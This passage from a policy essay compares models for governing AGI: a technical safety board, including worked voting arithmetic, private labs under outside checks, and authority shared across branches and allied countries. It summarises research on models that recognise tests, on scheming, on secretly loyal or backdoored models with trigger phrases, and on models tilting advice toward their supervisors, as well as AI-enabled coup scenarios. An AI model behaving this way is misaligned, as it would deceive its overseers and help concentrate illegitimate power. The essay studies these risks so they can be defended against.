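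An internal audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and would also try to show that the rules don't work. Anthropic has a group with a similar purpose, which attacks the company's alignment techniques and tests to find out how they could fail. These attacks matter because a superficial fix can hide a problem, for example by teaching a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Ordinary government auditors probably lack the expertise for this work, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project. Auditors could also sit on panels that hear technical dissent, as outside experts do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

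### An illustration of the voting rules

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the board has five members and each misjudges a safety case 30 percent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under simple majority rule, the board approves an unsafe model if at least three members are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent. The chance is 2.8 percent for exactly four and 0.2 percent for all five. Altogether, the board approves about 16 percent of unsafe models. If approval takes four votes, only the last two cases count, and the board approves about 3 percent.

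The stricter rule also blocks more safe models. The board approves a safe model only if at least four members judge it correctly, which happens just 53 percent of the time. It therefore rejects about 47 percent of safe models, compared with 16 percent under simple majority rule.

Requiring approval at several checkpoints would block safe models more often. If a safe model had to pass four such votes in a row, with independent errors in each, it would succeed only about 8 percent of the time. In practice, the team could return with better evidence after a refusal. But repeated votes would also give an unsafe model more chances, and its 3 percent chance of approval at one checkpoint would grow to about 9 percent over three attempts. A board should therefore ask what has changed before it votes again.

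The trade may still be worthwhile if a wrong approval could be irreversible and a wrong refusal would delay the program by some months. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved for a general model of committee voting that the best threshold never falls, and may rise, as wrong approvals become more harmful.

The assumption that members err independently is weak, because all five would read the same safety case and rely on many of the same tests. Suppose that a quarter of unsafe models have a flaw that fools every member, such as an ability to detect tests, and that each member errors independently on 6.7 percent of the rest, which keeps each member's overall error rate at 30 percent. The board would then approve about 25 percent of unsafe models whether it required three, four or five votes. Adding more members who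 would be fooled by the same flaw wouldn't help.

Errors can also overlap only partly. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation in underlying judgments was about 0.6, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means shared ones. The table uses their formula to apply that figure to the imaginary board.

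| Votes needed | Unsafe models approved, independent errors | Unsafe models approved, correlation 0.6 | Safe models rejected, independent errors | Safe models rejected, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 27% | 16% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 16% | 47% | 40% |

When members' errors overlap this much, the board approves as many unsafe models under the four-vote rule as it would by simple majority with independent errors, and it still rejects 40 percent of safe ones. Even an infinitely large board voting by simple majority would approve about 25 percent of unsafe models. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated committee is equivalent to, which is about two for these five members.

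The figure of 0.6 comes from AI models, and human experts may well disagree more. But they might disagree less if they all used the same AI system to digest a very long safety case. Li and Hai found that repeated judgments from a single model were almost perfectly correlated, so asking it again added very little. Who the members are, and whether they form their first opinions separately, could therefore matter more than the difference between three votes and four.

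### Who counts as an expert

Nuclear safety is an established profession, but expertise in the large-scale risks of AI is much harder to define. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a strong record in machine learning research isn't enough to qualify someone for the board. She cites informal polling at a leading machine learning conference, where many researchers didn't recognize the term "artificial general intelligence." She prefers candidates who understand loss of control and catastrophic misuse in particular. They might come from the Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called CAISI, from independent safety research groups, or from the offices that test new defense technology.

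In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, familiarity with basic ideas about catastrophic risk strongly predicted how much risk people saw, so choosing board members for that familiarity would tend to produce a worried board. The members may be worried because they know more, but opponents would say that the government had stacked the board. A president in a hurry could instead nominate equally credentialed people who see little danger. A limit on seats per party wouldn't prevent this, because the disagreement need not follow party lines.

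A qualified board would also need time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, causing such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini had neither.

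The six reviewers found important gaps. They doubted that severe harm requires stealth, because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any. They also found that DeepMind's sources did not establish "basic" awareness as the right minimum. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers blamed these gaps on the immaturity of the field rather than on DeepMind in particular.

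One round of this review took about four person-months. At that rate, five full-time board members would need more than three weeks for each safety case, or over three months for four checkpoints, even if they never sent anything back. They could delegate some of the work to staff, but they would then have to understand the staff's findings.

The team's advice on how to review a system suits a board whose members share blind spots. The team recommends that reviewers form their own views before discussing them and try to show that the system is unsafe, because its developers will have looked for reasons to think it is safe.

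Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues later addressed the risk that a decision-maker approves a document without understanding it, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They think this risk is growing because of time pressure and because AI can write coherent documents that no human has really thought through. They propose that each decision-maker make a personal statement claiming to understand the case well enough to decide. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it, revise it, and list whatever remains unclear. The researchers designed tests for these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone. A board could still start using the list of unclear points immediately, and a long list would be a good reason to vote no.

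Another outside review shows that some useful evidence may arrive only after the board votes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR would probably have disagreed, on the report's evidence alone, that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It came to agree partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been on the market for some time without any public report that it could automate research in any key field. A board voting before internal deployment could order more tests but would have no record of public use.

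### Where safety ends and strategy begins

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only whether it is technically safe to train or use a model. The president and other officials would decide what to do with the model's abilities and how to deal with foreign governments. She concedes that there is no "bright line" between the two kinds of decision.

Aschenbrenner's example of a possible three-month delay after China steals the weights shows why. If the board finds the safety case inadequate, it has in effect accepted the delay and whatever China does in the meantime, though it has no authority over China policy. Or its members, knowing about the theft, may settle for weaker evidence without quite admitting it to themselves. She acknowledges that fear of a rival could make the board more tolerant of risk.

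Her partial answer is to have a body independent of the people building AGI track foreign progress, since the builders could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious. Independent intelligence would give the board and the president a more accurate picture of the race, but they could still disagree about how much risk the race justified.

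The plan also lets the board set the acceptable level of risk, which by the National Research Council's reasoning is a value judgment. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project might tolerate less risk of irreversible loss of control than of concentrated power. Some citizens would reverse that order. Even the definition of harm is partly political. Barrett and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had left it to society to decide which harms count as severe. They therefore had to choose their own definition to review the safety case, and it included any single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses.

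It might be better for Congress to write the risk limit into law and for the board to decide whether the evidence shows that the limit is met. Voters could then remove the people who set Juniper's one-in-a-thousand limit. The board would still have a lot of discretion in judging the evidence, but it would no longer choose the limit.

Concentrated power is a bigger gap in the board's mandate. If Juniper were completely under control and obeyed every order from one person, a board that judges only technical safety might have no grounds to refuse it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes it a central aim to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Congress could widen the board's mandate to cover this danger, but the board's members would then be making constitutional judgments they weren't chosen to make.

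### If nobody can write an adequate safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse believes that the project should hold strictly to its standard of proof. She also thinks it may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them. So she concludes that pauses are likely and that her rules would delay AGI until scientists made some breakthroughs.

It is hard to guess how long that would take. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for writing safety cases for advanced AI are still at an early stage, and it is unclear whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) aims to improve safety cases with methods from older safety-critical industries, and includes a case study on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Better methods might shorten a pause, but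 they may not be ready before the models are.

Anthropic's experience suggests what can happen to a strict standard under pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Later versions also required an "affirmative case", similar to a safety case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached this point, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company dropped both the implied promise to pause and the affirmative case requirement.

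Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's reasons for the change. If Anthropic paused while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead. The old policy had also given the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy already had an escape clause. Anthropic has since made clear that it remains free to pause, and a trust that helps govern the company can now request outside reviews of its risk reports.

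These events support a binding board in one respect. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, but the managers of a single state project could not rewrite an act of Congress, and they would also have no domestic competitor. But if reporting a dangerous capability could stop work for a year, some staff would still have a reason not to look very hard for one. This is a strong argument for a separate risk team and auditors.

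China would still be a competitor. If the board found a long pause necessary, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the government tell Beijing, offer verifiable evidence of the danger and seek a treaty to limit AI development. Each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Inspectors in a data center can't tell permitted computations from forbidden ones by looking at the machines, so she proposes a research program on verification methods, including controls built into AI chips. She cites one proposal's estimate that a convincing prototype is about 18 months away and a RAND study's estimate that such technology will take several years.

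The board's first refusal could easily come before any of this works. The president would then have to stop the American program without knowing whether China had stopped too, and would probably ask Congress to weaken the board, which it could do by passing another act.

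## The case for leaving decisions with developers under outside checks

A government that wanted to finish its own model would always have a reason to weaken its safety board. The third camp would leave development to private companies, which would continue to decide what to train and when. Officials would buy, test or regulate the companies' models.

Much of the case is about knowledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices its builders make: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Many of these choices are small, such as whether an odd test result deserves another week of work, and no president or board could make them all.

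Private development also separates the builder from those who judge its work. If a company built Juniper, the government's testers would not be checking a colleague's work. An injured citizen could sue the company for negligence, whereas the federal government can be sued only where it has consented.

Amodei adds that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism needs rival employers and staff who can move between them, and Aschenbrenner's project would have neither. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in. He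 also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race to superintelligence at the same time, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate.

### Apollo instead of Manhattan

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States might want a huge national AGI effort but think the congressional commission chose the wrong model for it. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the RAND Corporation, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that the atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon program each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The bomb project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its guidance and propulsion technology had many uses.

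They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", so the country that applies it most widely would gain more than the country that invents it first. Wide use would depend on public trust. They point to American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons. A secret military AGI program could turn people against civilian AI in the same way. It would also commit the United States to a contest in building power plants and data centers, which China does very well.

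Their program would therefore spend money on more than a single model. It would set up offices to help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension services advise farmers. It would fund safety research, power generation, civilian uses such as health care, and technical approaches that companies neglect because they have invested heavily in current language models. It would build a national collection of data, including records of how experts solve hard problems. It would also present the work to China as peaceful science to try to avoid a military race.

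Chessen and Martell don't say who would approve a training run or write the model specification. Apollo is an awkward precedent for leaving those decisions to companies, because contractors built the spacecraft but NASA, whose safety record is mixed, decided when to launch. An AGI program could be open, civilian and spread across many firms and still be fully state-led. Chessen and Martell's argument is therefore stronger as a case against secrecy and military control than as a case for company control. Still, the government could pay for nearly everything on their list and leave control of the models to the labs.

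### Central planning and the number of labs

R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes any form of state control, including public shareholdings. It describes markets as a way of discovering what works, and notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. Officials choosing which companies and methods to support would probably have missed them. Under state control, firms would also learn that they could earn more by pleasing politicians than by improving their products.

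R Street's best example is the Trump administration's recent use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street fears that officials with a similar hold over an AI company would use it to influence the answers people get from the company's models. A president with a golden share in Juniper's developer could similarly ask for changes to the model specification.

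Another of its examples is less helpful to this camp because it involves private airlines under an outside regulator, which is roughly the arrangement the camp proposes for AI. The economist Alfred Kahn warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. He later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and decided that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. R Street accepts generally applicable regulation, though it counts licensing and extensive reviews among the harms of nationalization.

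Trial and error also works best when the errors are survivable and mainly hurt whoever makes them. An airline that sets a bad fare loses money, but a model that escapes its developer's control could hurt people who never used it.

R Street sees having many competing models as a protection against concentrated power, and it probably is one. But more labs also mean more chances of an accident. To use invented numbers, suppose that five labs each have an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophically losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. A single state project would be safer on this count unless its chance of losing control were nearly five times that of a typical lab. Good outside checks would lower the risk at every lab, so the case for private development depends a great deal on what those checks are.

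### Amodei's plan for private labs

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law that would leave AI development in private hands (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

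Two further principles would limit the speed of development. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend the period. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, although Amodei opposes a general pause.

If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a commercial release and, more unusually, internal training or use. It would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

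If a private company built Juniper under this law, the company would still write the model specification and decide when to start training. Juniper's ten thousand copies could not work on a successor for two or three months. Officials could stop the company, but they could not order it to train a model or tell it whose instructions Juniper should obey first. The company would still need its own rules for emergency shutdowns. Someone would also have to define "unacceptable," which raises the same question of acceptable risk that troubled the expert board.

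*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is a mostly favorable but unsatisfied response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports the power to block them, since he thinks trusting companies to weigh the public's risks would be worse. Using its model, his group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause and an attempt at an international agreement.

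Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's call for regulation got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but that describes the White House better than the other labs. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), and that week Microsoft's AI chief said there was no way forward without regulation. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor Stanton interviewed, expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

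### Control one lever at a time

Washington could also gain a great deal of control without passing a comprehensive law. Forecasters of soft nationalization list thirteen sets of powers that officials might use, including monitoring a lab's daily operations, vetting its staff, classifying its research, restricting its customers, allocating its computing power and buying its shares. They expect officials to add powers a few at a time and to take over a lab outright only as a last resort, as the Cairo Review also predicts.

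They think a full takeover is unlikely because private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and because companies such as Google have built their labs into the rest of their business. Shareholders would resist fiercely. Officials may not need ownership anyway, since an agency can control cyberweapons and keep advanced chips out of China without owning a lab. The partial controls that Washington had acquired by December 2026 fit this pattern of control without ownership fairly well.

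Company leaders would keep whatever decisions the government had not yet taken over. Officials would probably control who could buy Juniper, how the company guarded its weights and how the military used it. The company would still write most of the model specification, decide when to train and judge whether its safety evidence justified internal use. This division would reflect what worries security officials, which may not be where the risk is greatest.

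Critics of the forecast reply that the legal and financial obstacles would look small to a government that believed superintelligence was close. It might then take full control, or something hard to distinguish from it. The forecasters answer that politics moves slowly and officials might spend three to five years trying smaller measures first. AI may not allow that much time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

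### Commercial pressure

Developers admit that they have a reason to hurry. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

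Anthropic has shown some restraint on its own, but the effect is small. It delayed training its next model by six weeks and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on improving its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

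Amodei replies that a law binding every American lab would remove most of the commercial penalty for caution. He says self-regulation is not a complete solution, since a single careless company could endanger the public. To deal with competition from China, he relies on export controls, better security for model weights, and blocking Chinese access to data centers abroad. Lifland doubts that this would provide enough time, but a state project would face the same problem.

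No such law existed in early December 2026. The leading labs had signed a White House accord on September 29, agreeing to police themselves. That month David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, held that ensuring safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His approach would leave the decisions with developers without outside checks.

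### Rules written by incumbents

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs that large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. A $20 million compliance bill, for instance, would hardly matter to a lab spending billions on a model, but it would force a startup with $5 million to close.

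Critics outside the administration share some of his suspicion. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford for the industry's effective oligopoly to end unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

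The simplest answer to Sacks is that Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so a startup adapting a small model would have no obligations under them if Congress defined "frontier" narrowly. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress widened the definition to include small models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

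A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately is better evidence of the company's interests than either side's rhetoric. Politico published the draft in October, and Hashim (2026) reviewed its terms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, which led a lawyer at the think tank LawAI to predict that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

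These terms don't fit Sacks's charge very well, since cheap audits would be a poor way to keep startups out. They look more like a company's attempt to protect itself from the government. Hashim makes a similar point and adds that Anthropic's fear had some basis, because the executive branch had already targeted it.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the language overriding state laws. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Amodei's much tougher November outline called for licensed testers, let states go further than federal law in most areas, and kept companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the parts on state law and liability.

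The change suggests that outsiders can improve an incumbent's proposal if they can read it. But an essay is not legislative text, and the private draft shows what Anthropic was willing to give lawmakers as a starting point. Congress would need its own experts to write the thresholds and test standards, though states can supply some of the experience. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law to affect regulation elsewhere.

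### A private veto over something the state needs

A developer's right to refuse a use of its model would be weakest when the government most wanted to override it. Suppose Juniper's developer forbids its use for mass surveillance, and two years later Juniper runs the military's cyber defenses. If the company then objects to a new use, the government cannot easily replace the model, and no president would want to let the company withdraw it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed that officials will fight a supplier over such limits. They could also use the Defense Production Act, export controls or several of the powers on the soft nationalization list.

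Having several suppliers would help somewhat, because the military would have less reason to coerce one lab if it could buy from another. A broad program like Chessen and Martell's might keep more labs in business. But the contract would tend to go to whichever lab objected least, so a refusal might change the supplier without changing what the government did. A refusal could still cause a delay and draw public attention, unless the work was classified.

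Congress could instead write the most important limits into law, so that every supplier had to observe them. Officials could not avoid these limits by switching labs. The law would also address Luckey's complaint about companies making military policy through their contract terms. Developers would still build the models but would no longer decide what the government may do with them.

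## The case for sharing authority among several powers

A law that limits what officials may do with AI works only if somebody refuses to break it. In the past, a great many people could refuse. A president who tried to cancel an election would need soldiers to hold the streets, officials to issue orders and engineers to keep networks running, and any of them could refuse, stall or call a reporter.

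*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a ruler would no longer need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate once AI systems could do their work. A small group could then seize power without the thousands of accomplices this used to require. This could happen if an institution's AI workforce were openly loyal to whoever runs it, if someone hid a loyalty inside a model, or if a few people had sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

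A state-led AGI program could create all of these conditions, because one secretive organization would hold the best model and work closely with the military. The fourth camp concludes that no person, agency or company should be able to take the most dangerous steps alone. The obvious worry is a president with an obedient Juniper, but a chief executive whose company writes the army's software could also be dangerous.

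Refusal by soldiers and officials has always been an unreliable check, and many armies have gone along with coups. AI would also remove this check gradually, since a government that automated its office work but not its army would still need soldiers. The argument is strongest if AI agents do most of the state's work, but that is roughly what an AGI program would be trying to make possible.

### Hidden loyalties

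The military's priority in Juniper's specification is an overt loyalty, and anyone who can read the document can object to it. A secret loyalty is harder to deal with. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model.

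Researchers can already train simple versions into openly available models, and these versions evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's output. Kwon and colleagues also cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from a coup, but it shows that a widely used model can give one person's views special weight.

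Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how broadly they activate and how freely the model then acts. In the narrowest kind, Juniper might wait for a certain phrase and then approve one forged order. In the broadest, it would decide when and how to help its hidden master. An auditor might find the phrase by luck or by searching the training data, but the broadest kind has no fixed trigger to find.

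An attacker could also hide a loyalty from the developer, for example by tampering with the training data. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* therefore stresses integrity, meaning that nobody can secretly edit the weights, the data or the training infrastructure. If several institutions approved Juniper's specification but only one controlled its training, the others would need their own people watching the training run to know whether the model matched the specification.

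Kwon and colleagues think the problem is manageable because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators something to look for. For instance, auditors could give Juniper pairs of cases that differ only in the name of the official who stands to gain.

A similar experiment found that a model may favor its boss even if nobody has planted that loyalty in it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its spending. They told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and instructed it to be objective. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. When the company was on course to fall $30,000 short, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 4.3 percent for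 models reporting to the auditor.

That difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The result was clearer in a follow-up with four models. The shortfall raised recommended cuts by 12.2 percentage points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. In one case, a model's reasoning included the point that the bonus should not drive the decision, but its advice to the chief executive was to make the cut, with no mention of the bonus. Only five of the eight models showed a significant effect under the chief executive, most of the models were already old when So and Imas tested them, and So and Imas had chosen them partly for their range of responses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how common the bias is in current systems, but it suggests that Juniper's auditors should check what happens when they change the name at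 the top of the reporting line.

### Who may amend the specification

If Juniper did much of the state's work, its model specification would serve partly as a constitution. It would determine whose orders take precedence when two authorities disagree, and its amendment procedure would determine who could change that rule.

Suppose White House staff add a line to Juniper's specification telling it to put the president's orders ahead of a court's. To get human officials to follow such an instruction, the staff would have to persuade or frighten thousands of people, and some of them would leak it. The new line would apply to all ten thousand copies of Juniper as soon as engineers had trained and loaded the new version. If the specification were secret, judges might not find out until Juniper ignored a court order.

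One remedy is to require several decision-makers, such as the White House, the leaders of both parties in Congress and the safety board, to approve each version. Hardware might eventually help to enforce the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that would start a training run only after every decision-maker had approved it with a cryptographic signature, though engineers would still have to develop them. The signatures would show that the decision-makers had agreed to the run, but they would still need to inspect the data to know what the run would teach the model.

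Parties that had to agree on every sentence of a long specification might never finish. They could instead agree on only a short part, covering whose orders Juniper obeys, what it must refuse, and the rules for changing those clauses. Engineers could then write the rest, such as how Juniper should format a table or respond to a rude user.

### Obeying the law before any superior

The signatories would have to put something at the top of the list, and a growing legal literature proposes the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their superiors only within legal limits. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its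 superiors into trouble.

Officials obey the law in large part because they fear punishment, but an AI henchman has no punishment to fear. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could sue neither the agent, which is not a legal person, nor the medical staff, whom the agent had deceived. In a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner could not sue the government either.

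In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose barring AI agents from certain government jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law, much as the FBI and the armed forces turn away people with some criminal records. The government would have to verify this before giving an agent any power, including by testing whether it still obeys the law when instructed not to. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies as the proposal's central innovation. Governments could also refuse to use AI agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is usually the best course, because the public would lose the benefits of using them.

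The idea has a democratic appeal that a company's own list of values lacks, since legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it. But Juniper would often have to act before any court had ruled. If it followed the Justice Department's reading of the law, the president's own appointees would decide what it could refuse, and the safeguard would be weak when a president most wanted to get around it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it could instead predict what judges would decide. This would make it more independent of the president, but a secret program might do things that no judge has ever considered. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a model also leave open who decides what is lawful.

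Scholars at the August 2025 workshop in Cambridge raised other doubts. A developer would have to choose whether the model interprets statutes literally or according to their purpose, and that choice would apply to millions of decisions. People also tend to resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. AI has improved quickly at legal reasoning (OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025), but exams usually supply the relevant facts, which an official planning a coup would hide. Few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits and prosecution would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

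Juniper would decline to do the work, as a conscientious officer might, but would not need to fight anyone. People would have to do the rest.

### More than one branch with access

A model's refusal is a weaker safeguard if the president can have engineers retrain the model. Davidson and his coauthors also want several independent institutions to have access to powerful AI, so that a small group cannot keep it to itself. If the White House had Juniper and Congress did not, congressional staff might spend months examining records that Juniper had produced in an afternoon.

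Congress and the courts could each have their own copies of Juniper to search for illegal surveillance, study changes to the specification or test the executive's model for hidden loyalties. Copies of Juniper would be a poor choice for the last task because they might have the same loyalties, so a model from a different developer would be better. This is a reason to keep at least one capable lab outside the program, which a full merger of the companies would rule out.

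### A coalition of democracies

All branches of the American government could still agree to use AGI against the rest of the world, or one party could control them all. Some designs therefore give other countries a share of control. Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the training.

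The United States would own 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agreed not to train such models themselves, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the fundamentals of its specification, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The specification should prevent the model from being loyal to any single country or person.

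The first threshold, two-thirds of the vote, is weaker than it looks because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could pass the threshold without any ally. Only the second rule, which requires five of the eight other founders to agree, would then constrain Washington. Forethought's main proposal contains that rule, but the attached draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so anyone who took up the plan would need to add the rule to the treaty.

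Under these terms, the United States could not change Juniper's basic loyalties alone, but it could veto any change the others wanted. It could presumably start a training run by itself, since that is not on the list of major decisions, but the run would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. But a model has to be whole to run, so splitting the weights mainly protects stored copies. A government that seized a data center where Juniper was already running might not need anyone's permission to decrypt it.

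The note's author calls the plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and describes it as unfinished work on a line of research that the author does not plan to pursue. The author worries mainly that an international project would bring bureaucracy, bad decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development would, but still tentatively prefers it to the alternatives.

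### An American program with allied partners

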